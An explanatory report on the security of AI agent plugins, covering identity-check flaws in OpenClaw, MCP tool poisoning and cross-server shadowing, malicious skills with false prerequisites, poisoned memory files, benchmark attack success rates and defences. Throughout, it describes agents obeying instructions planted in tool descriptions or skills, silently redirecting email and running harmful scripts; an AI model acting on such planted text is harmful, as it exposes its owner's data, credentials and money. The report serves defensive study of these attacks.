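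The origin of the problem is clearest in OpenClaw's chat channels, where the agent could recognise approved senders by names that other people could take. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, every user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change at will. OpenClaw checked both against its list of approved senders and accepted a match on either. If the owner had approved "alice", any user could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. On Telegram, OpenClaw accepted usernames, which someone else can claim once the holder gives them up. The developers regarded approval by username as a feature, and an automated test confirmed that it worked. The fix reversed the test's expected result.

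Thirteen of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot had this cause, and they affected many messaging services. The developers of each adapter had separately chosen the readable name over the permanent ID. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw checks trust separately in each layer, and at each place in the code that needs the check, rather than at one common boundary. In their view, a single shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all thirteen.

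OpenClaw's release history after January fits this diagnosis. Version 2026.1.29 made a login compulsory for the gateway, but version 2026.2.6 still had to add a login check to the part that serves pages written by the agent. Until version 2026.2.12, the code that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage, treated every local connection as logged in. According to a GitLab advisory, this let strangers in through a reverse proxy. The developers had already addressed the same mistake in the gateway. Version 2026.2.19 added a token check to the browser connection. Up to version 2026.4.21, anyone who could reach the control page's start-up configuration could read it without a token, even with the login switched on, according to OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026).

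Separate checks also make severity ratings less informative. Suwansathit and colleagues show that three flaws, each rated moderate or high, together let an attacker go from a tool call to running code on the host without logging in. One of the flaws let a tool call choose the gateway address, and the software sent its access token there. A maintainer who ranks each report on its own could reasonably postpone fixing such a flaw.

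The distribution of the 470 advisories and their repeated causes are more informative than the total, which is a poor measure of how OpenClaw compares with other agents. OpenClaw's sudden popularity attracted many researchers, and an advisory records a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it. Totals also depend on what people count. *ASTELD*, for example, cites public trackers that listed somewhat more than 100 advisories by April.

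### Defaults in late 2026

As of October 2026, OpenClaw's gateway rejects empty passwords and example passwords copied from the documentation, and its security audit warns about any token shorter than 24 characters. But the shared token still grants full operator rights, even when a program connecting over the web interface requests narrower ones, so an owner who gives the token to a small script gives that script control of the whole agent.

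Internet scans reveal little about programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex, since these usually run in a terminal or code editor and do not accept incoming connections. Their important defaults are which actions need approval and what the agent loads from a project folder. A project can include a settings file that lists MCP servers. If the harness starts those servers as soon as someone opens the folder, the project's author can run code with that person's permissions before they type a request. Opening a stranger's project to read it then carries the same risk as installing a stranger's program. A safer default is to show the command for each server, start none until the user agrees, and ask again if the file changes. Automatic plugin updates raise a similar problem because they can change the code after the user has agreed to run it.

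OpenClaw has corrected related behaviour. Until version 2026.1.29, ordinary builds of its Mac app gave priority to command-line programs in a local project folder, so a planted program could replace a genuine one. Version 2026.2.19 blocks plugins in unsafe locations on disk. It also warns owners who have no list of approved plugins if it finds plugins that did not come with OpenClaw.

Some vendors offer stronger protection only as an extra, as OpenAI does with Lockdown Mode. NVIDIA's NemoClaw adds a sandbox and network restrictions to OpenClaw, but owners have to adopt it separately. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that combined local operation with security suitable for a large company. They classified each platform by its usual configuration and did not test fresh installations, so their result describes the market's general direction better than any one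 product's settings.

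## How can a plugin take over the agent that loads it?

A plugin's code or text can take over the agent that loads it. The code runs with the agent's permissions on the machine, like any other program the owner installs. The text enters the model's context, and if the model follows malicious instructions in it, the agent does the damage with its own tools and logins. A plugin that attacks through text needs no harmful code, because the model writes the commands.

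### Code, instructions and attacks that combine them

Skills can attack in both ways. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,944 malicious skills to compare tools that detect them. It defines a skill as the document SKILL.md and the set of scripts that come with it, and distinguishes three types of attack by where the harmful part is.

In code injection, the malicious code sits in a script or in a code block inside the skill's document. One skill that posed as a calculator contained nearly the same code as a malicious package from PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software. Both gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. The package's code ran at installation, and the skill's code ran when an agent used the skill.

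In prompt injection, the harmful part is an instruction in the skill's document, and the scripts can be harmless. Guo and colleagues compare one such skill, presented as working with Google Workspace, to a phishing email that urges a person to download a security update. The skill's document instructed the agent to download and run a program that the skill supposedly required.

In a mixed attack, the agent follows instructions in the document to download or write a file, and a script then uses that file to do the harm. Each part looks harmless when read alone, because the document appears to describe a routine set-up step and the script appears to be a program loading its settings.

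The taxonomy also lists fifteen harmful behaviours. Nine of them, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom, work with all three types of attack. The other six work only through instructions because they change how the model behaves, for instance by giving it a new role or slanting its answers. There are four places to put code, three ways to hide instructions and three ways to split an attack, which gives (9 × 4) + (15 × 3) + (9 × 3) = 108 combinations.

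Guo and colleagues generated skills for all 108, ran each skill with an agent in a sandbox, and kept those whose harmful behaviour appeared. For prompt injection, they also kept skills that the agent recognised and refused, so a skill's inclusion does not prove that its instructions worked.

### What each loading stage exposes

Each of the three stages in which a harness loads a skill gives a hostile author a different opening.

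At start-up, each skill's name and description are loaded into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. Li and colleagues point out that text there can influence the agent as soon as the skill is installed, even if nobody ever uses it. A reviewer who studies the long instructions but skims the short header therefore neglects the part with the widest reach. Anthropic limits descriptions to 1,024 characters and bans XML tags in them, but that still leaves room for several sentences of instructions.

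The description also determines when the model selects the skill, so the skill's author can word it to match the most valuable requests, such as those involving a password or a payment.

Once the agent reads all of SKILL.md, the skill's author has far more space for instructions. The author can also direct the agent to other files in the skill's folder or to a web page, so a review of SKILL.md alone may miss the harmful text.

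Scripts run only when the instructions call for them. Their source code normally stays out of the context, so the model does not see any malicious code they contain. Li and colleagues describe how researchers at Cato Networks built a skill advertised as a GIF converter to demonstrate the risk. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have noticed the attack.

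Scripts may also find credentials meant for other uses. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, while the agent runs, the harness puts the keys the owner has configured for individual skills into the host process's environment variables. A script that inherits those variables could read another skill's keys. Li and colleagues add that reading environment variables does not appear in file access records.

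### How a tool can do harm before anyone uses it

An MCP server's tool descriptions enter the model's context as soon as the harness connects to the server, before the model calls any tool. Attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions are called tool poisoning, a term from *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) by the security company Invariant Labs.

Invariant Labs tested the attack on Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The model followed instructions in the tool's description to read a credentials file and a private login key and to pass their contents in an extra parameter. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full parameters, so a user who thought they were approving an addition also approved sending the key.

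That attack still needed a call to the poisoned tool. *Jumping the line*, by another security company, Trail of Bits, shows that an attack can work without one. Its example is a tool description that misinforms the model about the user's operating system and claims that every command must start with a certain prefix. The prefix would let every account on the machine read and change the user's files. The models Trail of Bits tested, including in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, followed the instruction while using other tools.

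MCP's safety principles call for the user's consent before a tool runs. In this attack, the harmful text is already in the context before the user is asked for consent, and the request is for a different, legitimate tool. A careful user could still notice the odd prefix if the harness displays the full command. But Trail of Bits observes that people often ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well, which makes it hard for them to spot a harmful addition.

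*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes three places where a server can insert text: the tool's description, which the model reads while it plans; the parameter descriptions, which it reads while filling in the parameters; and the tool's response, which it reads after the call. Shaikh and Montaruli examined eleven frameworks (software kits for building agents) and OpenAI's plain programming interface. None checked the descriptions before passing them to the model, and 22.9% of test attacks succeeded across 18 models.

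One framework, Pydantic AI, blocked some attacks by accident. It does not allow two registered tools to share a name, which stopped the attacks in the 14 of 45 test scenarios where the malicious server had copied a legitimate tool's name. The check does not examine the tool's description, so an attacker can avoid it by choosing another name.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations, and all four declined to treat them as flaws in their own software. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host application should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes agent frameworks, said its library should pass on the information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said that whoever connects a server has already chosen to trust it. Each reply is reasonable for a single component, since the developers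 of a general-purpose library cannot know which instructions an owner wants. But as a result, no component checks the server's text, and the owner may never see it.

A poisoned tool can work without an obvious command. *AI Tool Poisoning* (2026), from the security software vendor CrowdStrike, describes a tool whose usage example contains an attacker's web address, which the model may copy. In another example, a tool for creating user accounts accepts an extra parameter that makes the new user an administrator. This is closer to a badly designed permission than to a prompt injection, and the remedy is to remove the parameter.

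### How one server changes the use of another

A malicious MCP server can affect how an agent uses other servers' tools. Each server has a separate connection, but the harness puts all the tool descriptions into the same context, so one server's description can include instructions for using another server's tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this cross-server tool shadowing and notes that the malicious server never calls the trusted tool itself.

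Invariant Labs showed that a malicious plugin can change how an agent uses a trusted one. They connected Cursor's agent to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered to add numbers. In the adding tool's description, they wrote that all email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent the user's messages to that address, even when the user had named another recipient, and did not mention the change. The attack worked even if nobody used the adding tool. The session record showed only a call to the trusted email tool, and the wrong address appeared only in that call's parameters.

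Willison connects such attacks to the confused deputy, since the email server has no way to tell that a third party chose the recipient.

A malicious server can also target data that a trusted server holds. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. The attacker did not need to break into WhatsApp or the server that connected to it.

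The NSA also warns about name collisions, in which two tools have the same name and the harness runs the attacker's version. Ordinary code can prevent this by identifying each tool by its server as well as its name. This does not help against shadowing, because the harness runs the correct tool with the wrong parameters.

An owner cannot judge a new server only by what its own tools can do. A weather server with no access to email may still influence how the agent sends email. Trail of Bits recommends disabling servers not in use, which removes their text from the context. Running an untrusted server in a separate agent, without access to email or private files, would give more protection.

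### Why one approval covers so much

An owner who installs a skill gives it unusually broad approval. Li and colleagues explain that this approval lasts for all later sessions and does not distinguish between harmless and irreversible actions. Someone who installed the GIF converter to convert images had also allowed it to download programs and write files.

An earlier design, ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, was much stricter. Each plugin had to list its operations in a formal description, and the model could request only those operations. The code ran on the plugin maker's servers, users switched plugins on for one conversation at a time, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. Few developers and users adopted them, partly because they required programming knowledge and could not express longer procedures. Skills removed these obstacles but also dropped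 the formal list of operations. Li and colleagues argue that without this list, a sandbox is also harder to judge, because the owner does not know what access the skill legitimately needs.

A malicious software package can do as much damage as a malicious skill, since its code often runs with all the rights of the user who installs it. But a package has to contain or fetch harmful code, whereas a skill can consist of a few sentences. The skill can also use an agent that is already logged in to the owner's email and calendar. The effect of its text depends on the model and on what the owner asks, so a reviewer cannot predict everything the skill might cause by reading it.

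A browser extension has to declare its permissions, and the browser blocks functions that the declaration does not cover. Many extensions request access to every website, so this limit can be loose, but it applies to each extension separately. In most agent software, by contrast, a skill has no permissions of its own. When the model calls a tool while following a skill's instructions, the harness receives the same kind of request as when the owner asked for the action.

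OpenClaw's list of allowed skills controls which skills each agent can see, but the documentation warns that it is not a "host shell authorization boundary". An agent limited to one skill can still run any command that its shell permits, and the instructions in that skill can tell it to do so.

In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose giving skills declared permissions like those of Android apps and checking each action. They acknowledge that, unlike an app, a skill can alter the model's reasoning through its text before the model calls any tool, so their design also regulates what a skill may load into the context. Limiting actions alone would stop a calendar skill from reading passwords, but the skill's text could still lead the model to invite the wrong person to a meeting.

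### A calendar skill with a false prerequisite

Suppose an owner installs a skill from ClawHub advertised for finding free time and booking meetings. Its instructions for using the calendar are correct, but its "Prerequisites" section lists a helper program as required and gives a download link. The helper is malware that steals passwords.

The next day, the owner asks the agent to arrange a meeting for Thursday. The model matches the request to the skill's description and reads the instructions. It treats the helper as a normal part of the set-up, downloads it and runs it. Then it books the meeting, so the owner has no reason to look further.

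False dependencies like the one in the calendar skill are common. Guo and colleagues found them in 86.3% of the 703 malicious skills they collected from public sources, although two accounts had published about four-fifths of the collection. Such skills are hard to classify as either prompt injection or code injection because, as in the calendar skill, text starts the attack and code completes it. Guo and colleagues use a skill of this kind to illustrate prompt injection, yet they class most of the collected skills as code injection and report almost no prompt injection among them.

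At each step, the owner, the harness or the operating system has a different chance to stop the attack:

| Step | Person | Harness | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner installs the skill | Can read the instructions and question the download | Can run an installation check and reject the skill | Has only text files to examine |
| The model reads the instructions | Usually sees nothing unusual | Can withhold the skill from this agent | Cannot tell good instructions from bad |
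| The agent downloads the helper | Can refuse, if the harness asks | Can reject commands that are not on an approved list | Can block connections to unknown addresses |
| The agent starts the helper | Can refuse, if the harness asks | Can reject the command | Can block unknown programs or confine them to a sandbox |
| The helper collects and sends passwords | Has no request to refuse | Sees no further tool calls from the helper | Can deny access to the files or the network |

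The model itself might also refuse to install the helper, but the owner cannot count on this.

A standard OpenClaw installation has no confirmation prompts and no sandbox, so installing the skill may be the only decision the owner gets to make. OpenClaw advises people to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them first. ClawHub displays security scan results, and operators can configure a program that inspects every skill before installation. These measures all depend on somebody recognising that the prerequisite is false.

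Requiring confirmation would give the owner another chance to block the command, but the request would come with a plausible explanation, and someone who has just installed a calendar skill may well believe that it needs a helper program. A list of approved commands is more dependable here, provided it excludes general-purpose programs that can download and run other software.

Once the helper is running, it no longer needs the model or the harness. It can open files directly, without making tool calls that the harness could check. Only limits set outside the harness can then contain it, such as a sandbox without access to the owner's passwords. Blocking all network access would also stop the theft, but an online calendar would stop working too, so the owner would have to allow connections to the calendar service and block the rest.

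The same skill can therefore be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. According to Anthropic's documentation, skills used through the Claude API, the company's interface for developers, cannot access the internet or install packages while they run, so the download would fail. In Claude Code, skills have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code has since gained modes that restrict access to files and the network, but users have to turn them on.

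If the owner later deletes the skill, the helper will remain on the computer. The owner will have to remove it separately and replace every password it could have read.

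## How often do models obey poisoned plugins, and how long does the effect last?

Since August 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) that measure how often models act on harmful instructions in plugins. Agents carried out the harmful action in about 3% to 100% of test attacks (the attack success rate), depending on the model, the harness and whether the harm came from text or a script.

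### Poisoned tool descriptions in 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. It used 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools, and 1,348 test cases drafted by language models and checked by people. Each case paired an ordinary request with an extra tool whose description contained a harmful instruction. The model could carry out the instruction only through one of the server's genuine tools, such as one that reads files, so the poisoned tool never had to run. An attack counted as successful if the model issued the harmful tool call. The test included no confirmation prompt or sandbox that might have stopped the call.

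The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. Attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%) and least often against Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off (5.1%). The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, changed one parameter of an action the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email.

Models rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request as if the harmful text were not there. A low attack success rate in this benchmark may therefore mean that a model overlooked the instruction, which is less reassuring than a refusal.

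Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence on reasoning supports this. Turning reasoning on raised the rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the three larger Qwen3 models had similar increases. The evidence on model size is weaker, because the rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

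Results also depend heavily on how well the test attacks suit the place where they appear. Attacks from an older benchmark, written for the results that tools return, had a success rate near zero when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. A model can therefore score well because the attacks were poorly suited to where they were placed.

### Poisoned skills in 2026

A skill consists of instructions, so a model cannot treat an instruction as suspicious merely because it appears in one. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents separate harmful instructions from useful ones. They added harmful instructions to 23 skills and paired them with real tasks, which gave 202 combinations. In 76, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as to delete the whole file system or encrypt files for ransom. In the other 126, the harm depended on context.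 For example, one presentation skill included an instruction to upload every edited document to a backup server, which is sensible if the owner's company runs the server but is theft if an attacker runs it.

A single attempt with the plainly harmful instructions succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% against Claude Opus 4.5, 18.3% against GPT-5.2 and 68.3% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The context-dependent instructions succeeded much more often, between 41% and 79% of the time. But Schmotz and colleagues had given the agents no rule about such actions in this condition, so some of these successes were reasonable behaviour by an agent with no grounds for suspicion.

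A fairer test is whether the agent obeys after a warning. The researchers added a rule to the system prompt stating that the action violated policy. Averaged over three models, this lowered the rate of obedience from 46.8% to 26.1%. Most of that benefit disappeared when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description, which the harness loads into the system prompt too. The rate with the warning was then 43.7%.

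*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) places harmful material both in skills and in the files around them, such as helper scripts, notes and stored memories. Its 155 cases build on 47 ordinary tasks, and the user's request is always harmless. A program checks each run for traces of the harmful action, such as private data in the finished document.

| Harness | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
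|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

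GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks but still carried out four in ten attacks, so a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant. The harness can matter as much as the model. GLM-5.1 carried out half the attacks in Codex but only a third in Claude Code. But MiniMax-M2.7 did about equally badly in both, so an owner cannot assume that one harness is safer with every model.

These figures appear reproducible. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027) reran the same 155 cases for *TRUSS*, a July 2027 conference paper, and got 38.7% for GPT-5.5 and 46.5% for GPT-5.4, both within about three points of the original results. They then used software to monitor an agent using each skill in a controlled environment and rewrite the parts of the skill that caused harm. This halved the rate for GPT-5.5 to 19.4% and lowered the rate for GPT-5.4 to 29.7%. None of these experiments tested a model newer than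 GPT-5.5, so these rates do not describe the models that companies released in late 2026.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences between harnesses. The researchers ran 205 test attacks on OpenClaw and five products derived from it or connected to it. The attacks cover 13 stages of an intrusion, from scouting a network to disrupting a business. They do not specifically test poisoned plugins, but they indicate what an agent will do once a hostile request has reached it.

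Attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 66.7% of the time in Moonshot AI's KimiClaw but only 8.3% of the time in OpenClaw, although both used the same model, Kimi K2.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and looser controls while a task runs. Scouting was the most common weakness, with an average success rate above 65%, because it uses the same commands as routine administration. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini allowed 71.4% of the scouting attacks but none of the data thefts. Each stage had only about 16 cases on average, so a single case can change these percentages by several points.

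### A live agent, poisoned in one session and triggered in another

Most of these tests run within one task, so they do not cover attacks that someone plants in an agent's memory or skills and triggers in a later session. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIK-Bench, which tests such delayed attacks on a working OpenClaw installation. The letters stand for three kinds of stored material: capability (skills), identity (files that describe the agent, its owner and its rules) and knowledge (the memory file MEMORY.md and, in some tests, the current conversation).

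The agent ran on a Mac Mini with access to local files, a real Gmail account and the payment service Stripe. The Stripe account was in test mode, so no money moved, and the researchers controlled every address that received email. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, including sending out a passport scan, refunding all recent payments and deleting the agent's workspace.

The researchers tested each model on 88 cases and ran every case five times. Twelve were baseline cases, in which they made the request without poisoning anything. The other 76 were attacks, with 24 on knowledge, 26 on identity and 26 through skills.

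A typical attack took two sessions. In the first, a message led the agent to record a false habit in its memory, such as regularly issuing refunds in batches. In the second, someone asked for "the usual refund pass", and the agent looked up the habit and issued the refunds. Without the false memory, the agent had treated batch refunds as a serious step and asked for confirmation. In the skill attacks, the researchers installed the poisoned skill first and made an ordinary request later. Only 12 of the knowledge cases took place within a single conversation.

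An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without stalling or asking a question first. The researchers confirmed the result externally, for instance by checking that an email had arrived.

| Model | No poisoning | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
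| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

Poisoning raised the average success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. Even Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, carried out more than three times as many harmful actions as before.

The figures describe what happens after an attacker has gained access. The researchers installed every poisoned skill themselves and sent the false memories to the agent as messages, which strangers cannot do by default. People with experience of attacking OpenClaw wrote all the cases by hand. The rates are good evidence that the model seldom protects the owner of a poisoned agent, but they show little about how often an average owner would end up with one.

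### Why scripts escape the model's judgement

The 26 cases in the column for poisoned skills fall into two groups with very different results. The harmful instruction was in the text of SKILL.md in 12 cases and in a script in the other 14.

| Model | Harm in the skill's text | Harm in a script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
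| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all the harmful text but ran every harmful script. Its overall rate of 55.4% is the average of these two results, weighted by the number of cases. A reader who sees only that number might wrongly conclude that the model catches about half of poisoned skills.

The difference arises because the model reads SKILL.md but normally doesn't read a script's source code. In one test, the owner asked for information about an internet address, and a skill offered a script to look it up. The script returned the correct information but also deleted the agent's workspace in the background, so the model never had to decide whether to delete anything.

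GPT-5.4 did better because it sometimes opened a script before running it and refused to run it if the contents looked suspicious. OpenClaw does not require this check. This check would also miss a script that looks harmless but downloads the harmful part when it runs.

*Skill-Inject* found a smaller gap in the same direction. For plainly harmful instructions, attacks through scripts succeeded 62.8% of the time and attacks through text 53.7%. For context-dependent instructions, the rates were 71.8% and 53.8%. Schmotz and colleagues observed that the model often ran the script without checking it first.

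One result from *SkillSafetyBench* seems to conflict with this but probably doesn't. Attacks that tampered with the software running the task, for example by replacing a program that loads files, had the lowest average success rate of the six groups, at 19.2%, while attacks that misled the agent with false rules or sources had the highest, at 58.7%. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious about visible changes to how programs run. In CIK-Bench, the agent only had to start a script that came with the skill and did the job.

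Better models may therefore make text attacks rare without doing much about scripts. Only limits enforced outside the model apply equally to both.

### Warnings, checklists and protected files

Wang and colleagues also tested three defences on CIK-Bench, using only Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest success rates. Each defence gave the agent more text to consider. The first added facts to the agent's memory, such as that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules to its identity files, including one to confirm before acting on outside systems. The third was a security skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist the agent goes through before any action with serious consequences. It includes whether the owner clearly asked for the action and whether it can be undone.

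| Defence | No poisoning | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in identity files | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist worked well against false memories and false identity information, but 63.8% of attacks through skills still succeeded. That is about what one would expect if the checklist stopped most text attacks but no scripts, since the 14 script cases make up 54% of the skill attacks.

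The checklist also has to be in the agent's context to work. When the researchers installed GuardianClaw but did not load it at the start of each session, the agent did not open it on its own, even before sensitive actions. Attacks then succeeded 71.7% of the time with poisoned knowledge, 76.2% with poisoned identity and 83.1% with poisoned skills, not far below the rates with no defence. An owner could easily install such a skill and believe it was working.

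The fourth defence, file protection, aimed to keep false information out of the memory and identity files. It was another instruction to the model, which told the agent to show the owner any lasting change to these files and wait for approval, but it did not lock them. Averaged over all four models, the share of malicious changes that reached the files fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate changes that did so, such as noting a new contact, also fell, from 100% to about 6%.

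Wang and colleagues see a basic conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn, since the models could not tell good updates from bad ones. The conflict may be less severe in practice, because the agent's instructions were to propose a change and wait. An owner who answered could presumably still have approved many of the legitimate updates, but would have had to handle more questions and spot the bad updates.

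*SkillSafetyBench* points to similar limits. Jin and colleagues gave Codex a written safety policy, which reduced successful attacks but also the number of tasks it completed. For Claude Code, they used automatic checks on tool calls, which blocked several risky calls but did not lower the overall attack success rate.

### What remains after the owner deletes the plugin

Deleting a skill removes its folder, but not what the agent or the skill's scripts have written elsewhere. Li and colleagues list persistence through altered memory and configuration files as a separate category of skill-based threat.

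| What can remain | When it takes effect again |
|---|---|
| A false entry in a memory or identity file | At the start of each session, when the harness loads the file |
| An extra MCP server in the agent's configuration | Whenever the harness connects to the server and loads its tool descriptions |
| A start-up hook | When the user starts a session or opens a project folder |
| A background program | All the time, or when a certain event occurs |
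| A stolen password or token | Whenever the attacker uses it, until the owner replaces it |

False information is especially effective when it is stored in an agent's memory. In CIK-Bench, agents carried out the harmful request in 90.8% of cases on average once a false fact was in MEMORY.md, compared with 70% when researchers planted the false context earlier in the same conversation. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 80% and 40%. Agents seem to trust their own notes more than what someone has just told them. The memory entry also does not record that a plugin or a stranger caused it, so an owner who removes the plugin has no obvious reason to look for the entry.

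In an experiment by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, harmful text spread from one agent to another through files that their harnesses load repeatedly (The Hacker News, *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files*, 2026). A one-paragraph warning reduced the spread to nearly zero. The warning in *Skill-Inject* was much less effective, perhaps because a harmful step in an otherwise useful procedure is harder to recognise than an instruction to copy text onward.

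Criminals already use configuration files and start-up hooks. Most known cases began with poisoned software packages rather than agent plugins, but a malicious skill's script could write to the same files. The security company Socket found a worm (a program that spreads by itself) in at least 19 packages on npm, the public catalogue of JavaScript software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*, the worm added a hidden MCP server to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other assistants. The server's text contained instructions for the assistant to collect login keys and cloud credentials. On developers' own machines, the worm waited two to four days before searching more thoroughly and spreading. By then, few people would connect the activity with a package they had installed.

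A related worm appeared in May 2026. Akamai, which sells security services, reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud* that the worm added hooks to Claude Code and automatic tasks to the code editor VS Code. Both remain after the user uninstalls the infected package because they are stored in other programs' settings. The worm also left a background program that monitored a stolen access token and immediately erased the owner's home directory if the token was revoked. Revoking stolen credentials is normally among the first steps after a break-in, but here the owner had to stop the background program first.

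Google's threat researchers described similar behaviour in a report of 8 September 2026, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. They said that password-stealing malware called Dustmaker adds or changes files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. Developers rarely look in these folders, and the assistants often change the files themselves, so a new file attracts little attention.

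### From one hijacked session to a hundred repositories

An infection can also outlast the clean-up of the machine where it began. Google's security company Mandiant described such a case in September 2026, at a software company it did not name. The account in The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) gives the sequence:

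1. An attacker took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant.
2. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned.
3. Once somebody had accepted the recommendation, the attacker used the session to install a program that steals credentials.
4. The attacker also stole OAuth tokens for GitHub, where the company kept its code.
5. The attacker released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories and stole source code and stored secrets.
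6. The attacker poisoned a package published under the company's own name. Another employee installed it, which caused a second infection.

According to Akamai, the original Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 stole a token for publishing packages, listed every package the token could change, added malicious code to each one and republished them. It could then steal another token from any developer who installed one of these packages.

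Mandiant has not disclosed when the intrusion took place or how the attacker got into the session, so it is unclear whether the model followed a prompt injection or the attacker controlled the assistant in some other way. Also, the first malicious software was a PyPI package, not an agent plugin.

The case shows how much an attacker can gain from a single assistant session. The assistant's recommendation made the poisoned package seem credible, and the developer's access let the attacker reach the company's code. After the sixth step, cleaning the first developer's computer would no longer have been enough, because the company's own package was spreading the infection. Mandiant recommends checking suggested packages against an approved list and keeping long-lived tokens where an assistant's extensions cannot read them directly.

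### How small success rates add up

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Sending 500 emails costs an attacker almost nothing, and one success may be enough to plant a false memory or steal a token.

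Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next. They often aren't, since a model that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore it again. *Skill-Inject* allows a rough check of independence, because Schmotz and colleagues put each plainly harmful instruction at five different positions in a skill and counted how often at least one of the five attempts succeeded. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

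| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five | Formula for five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% | Over 99% |

The comparison is approximate because the two measured columns use different sets of instructions and different models to judge success. Still, the formula overestimates the benefit of repetition for every model. For Haiku 4.5, moving the instruction around did not help the attacker.

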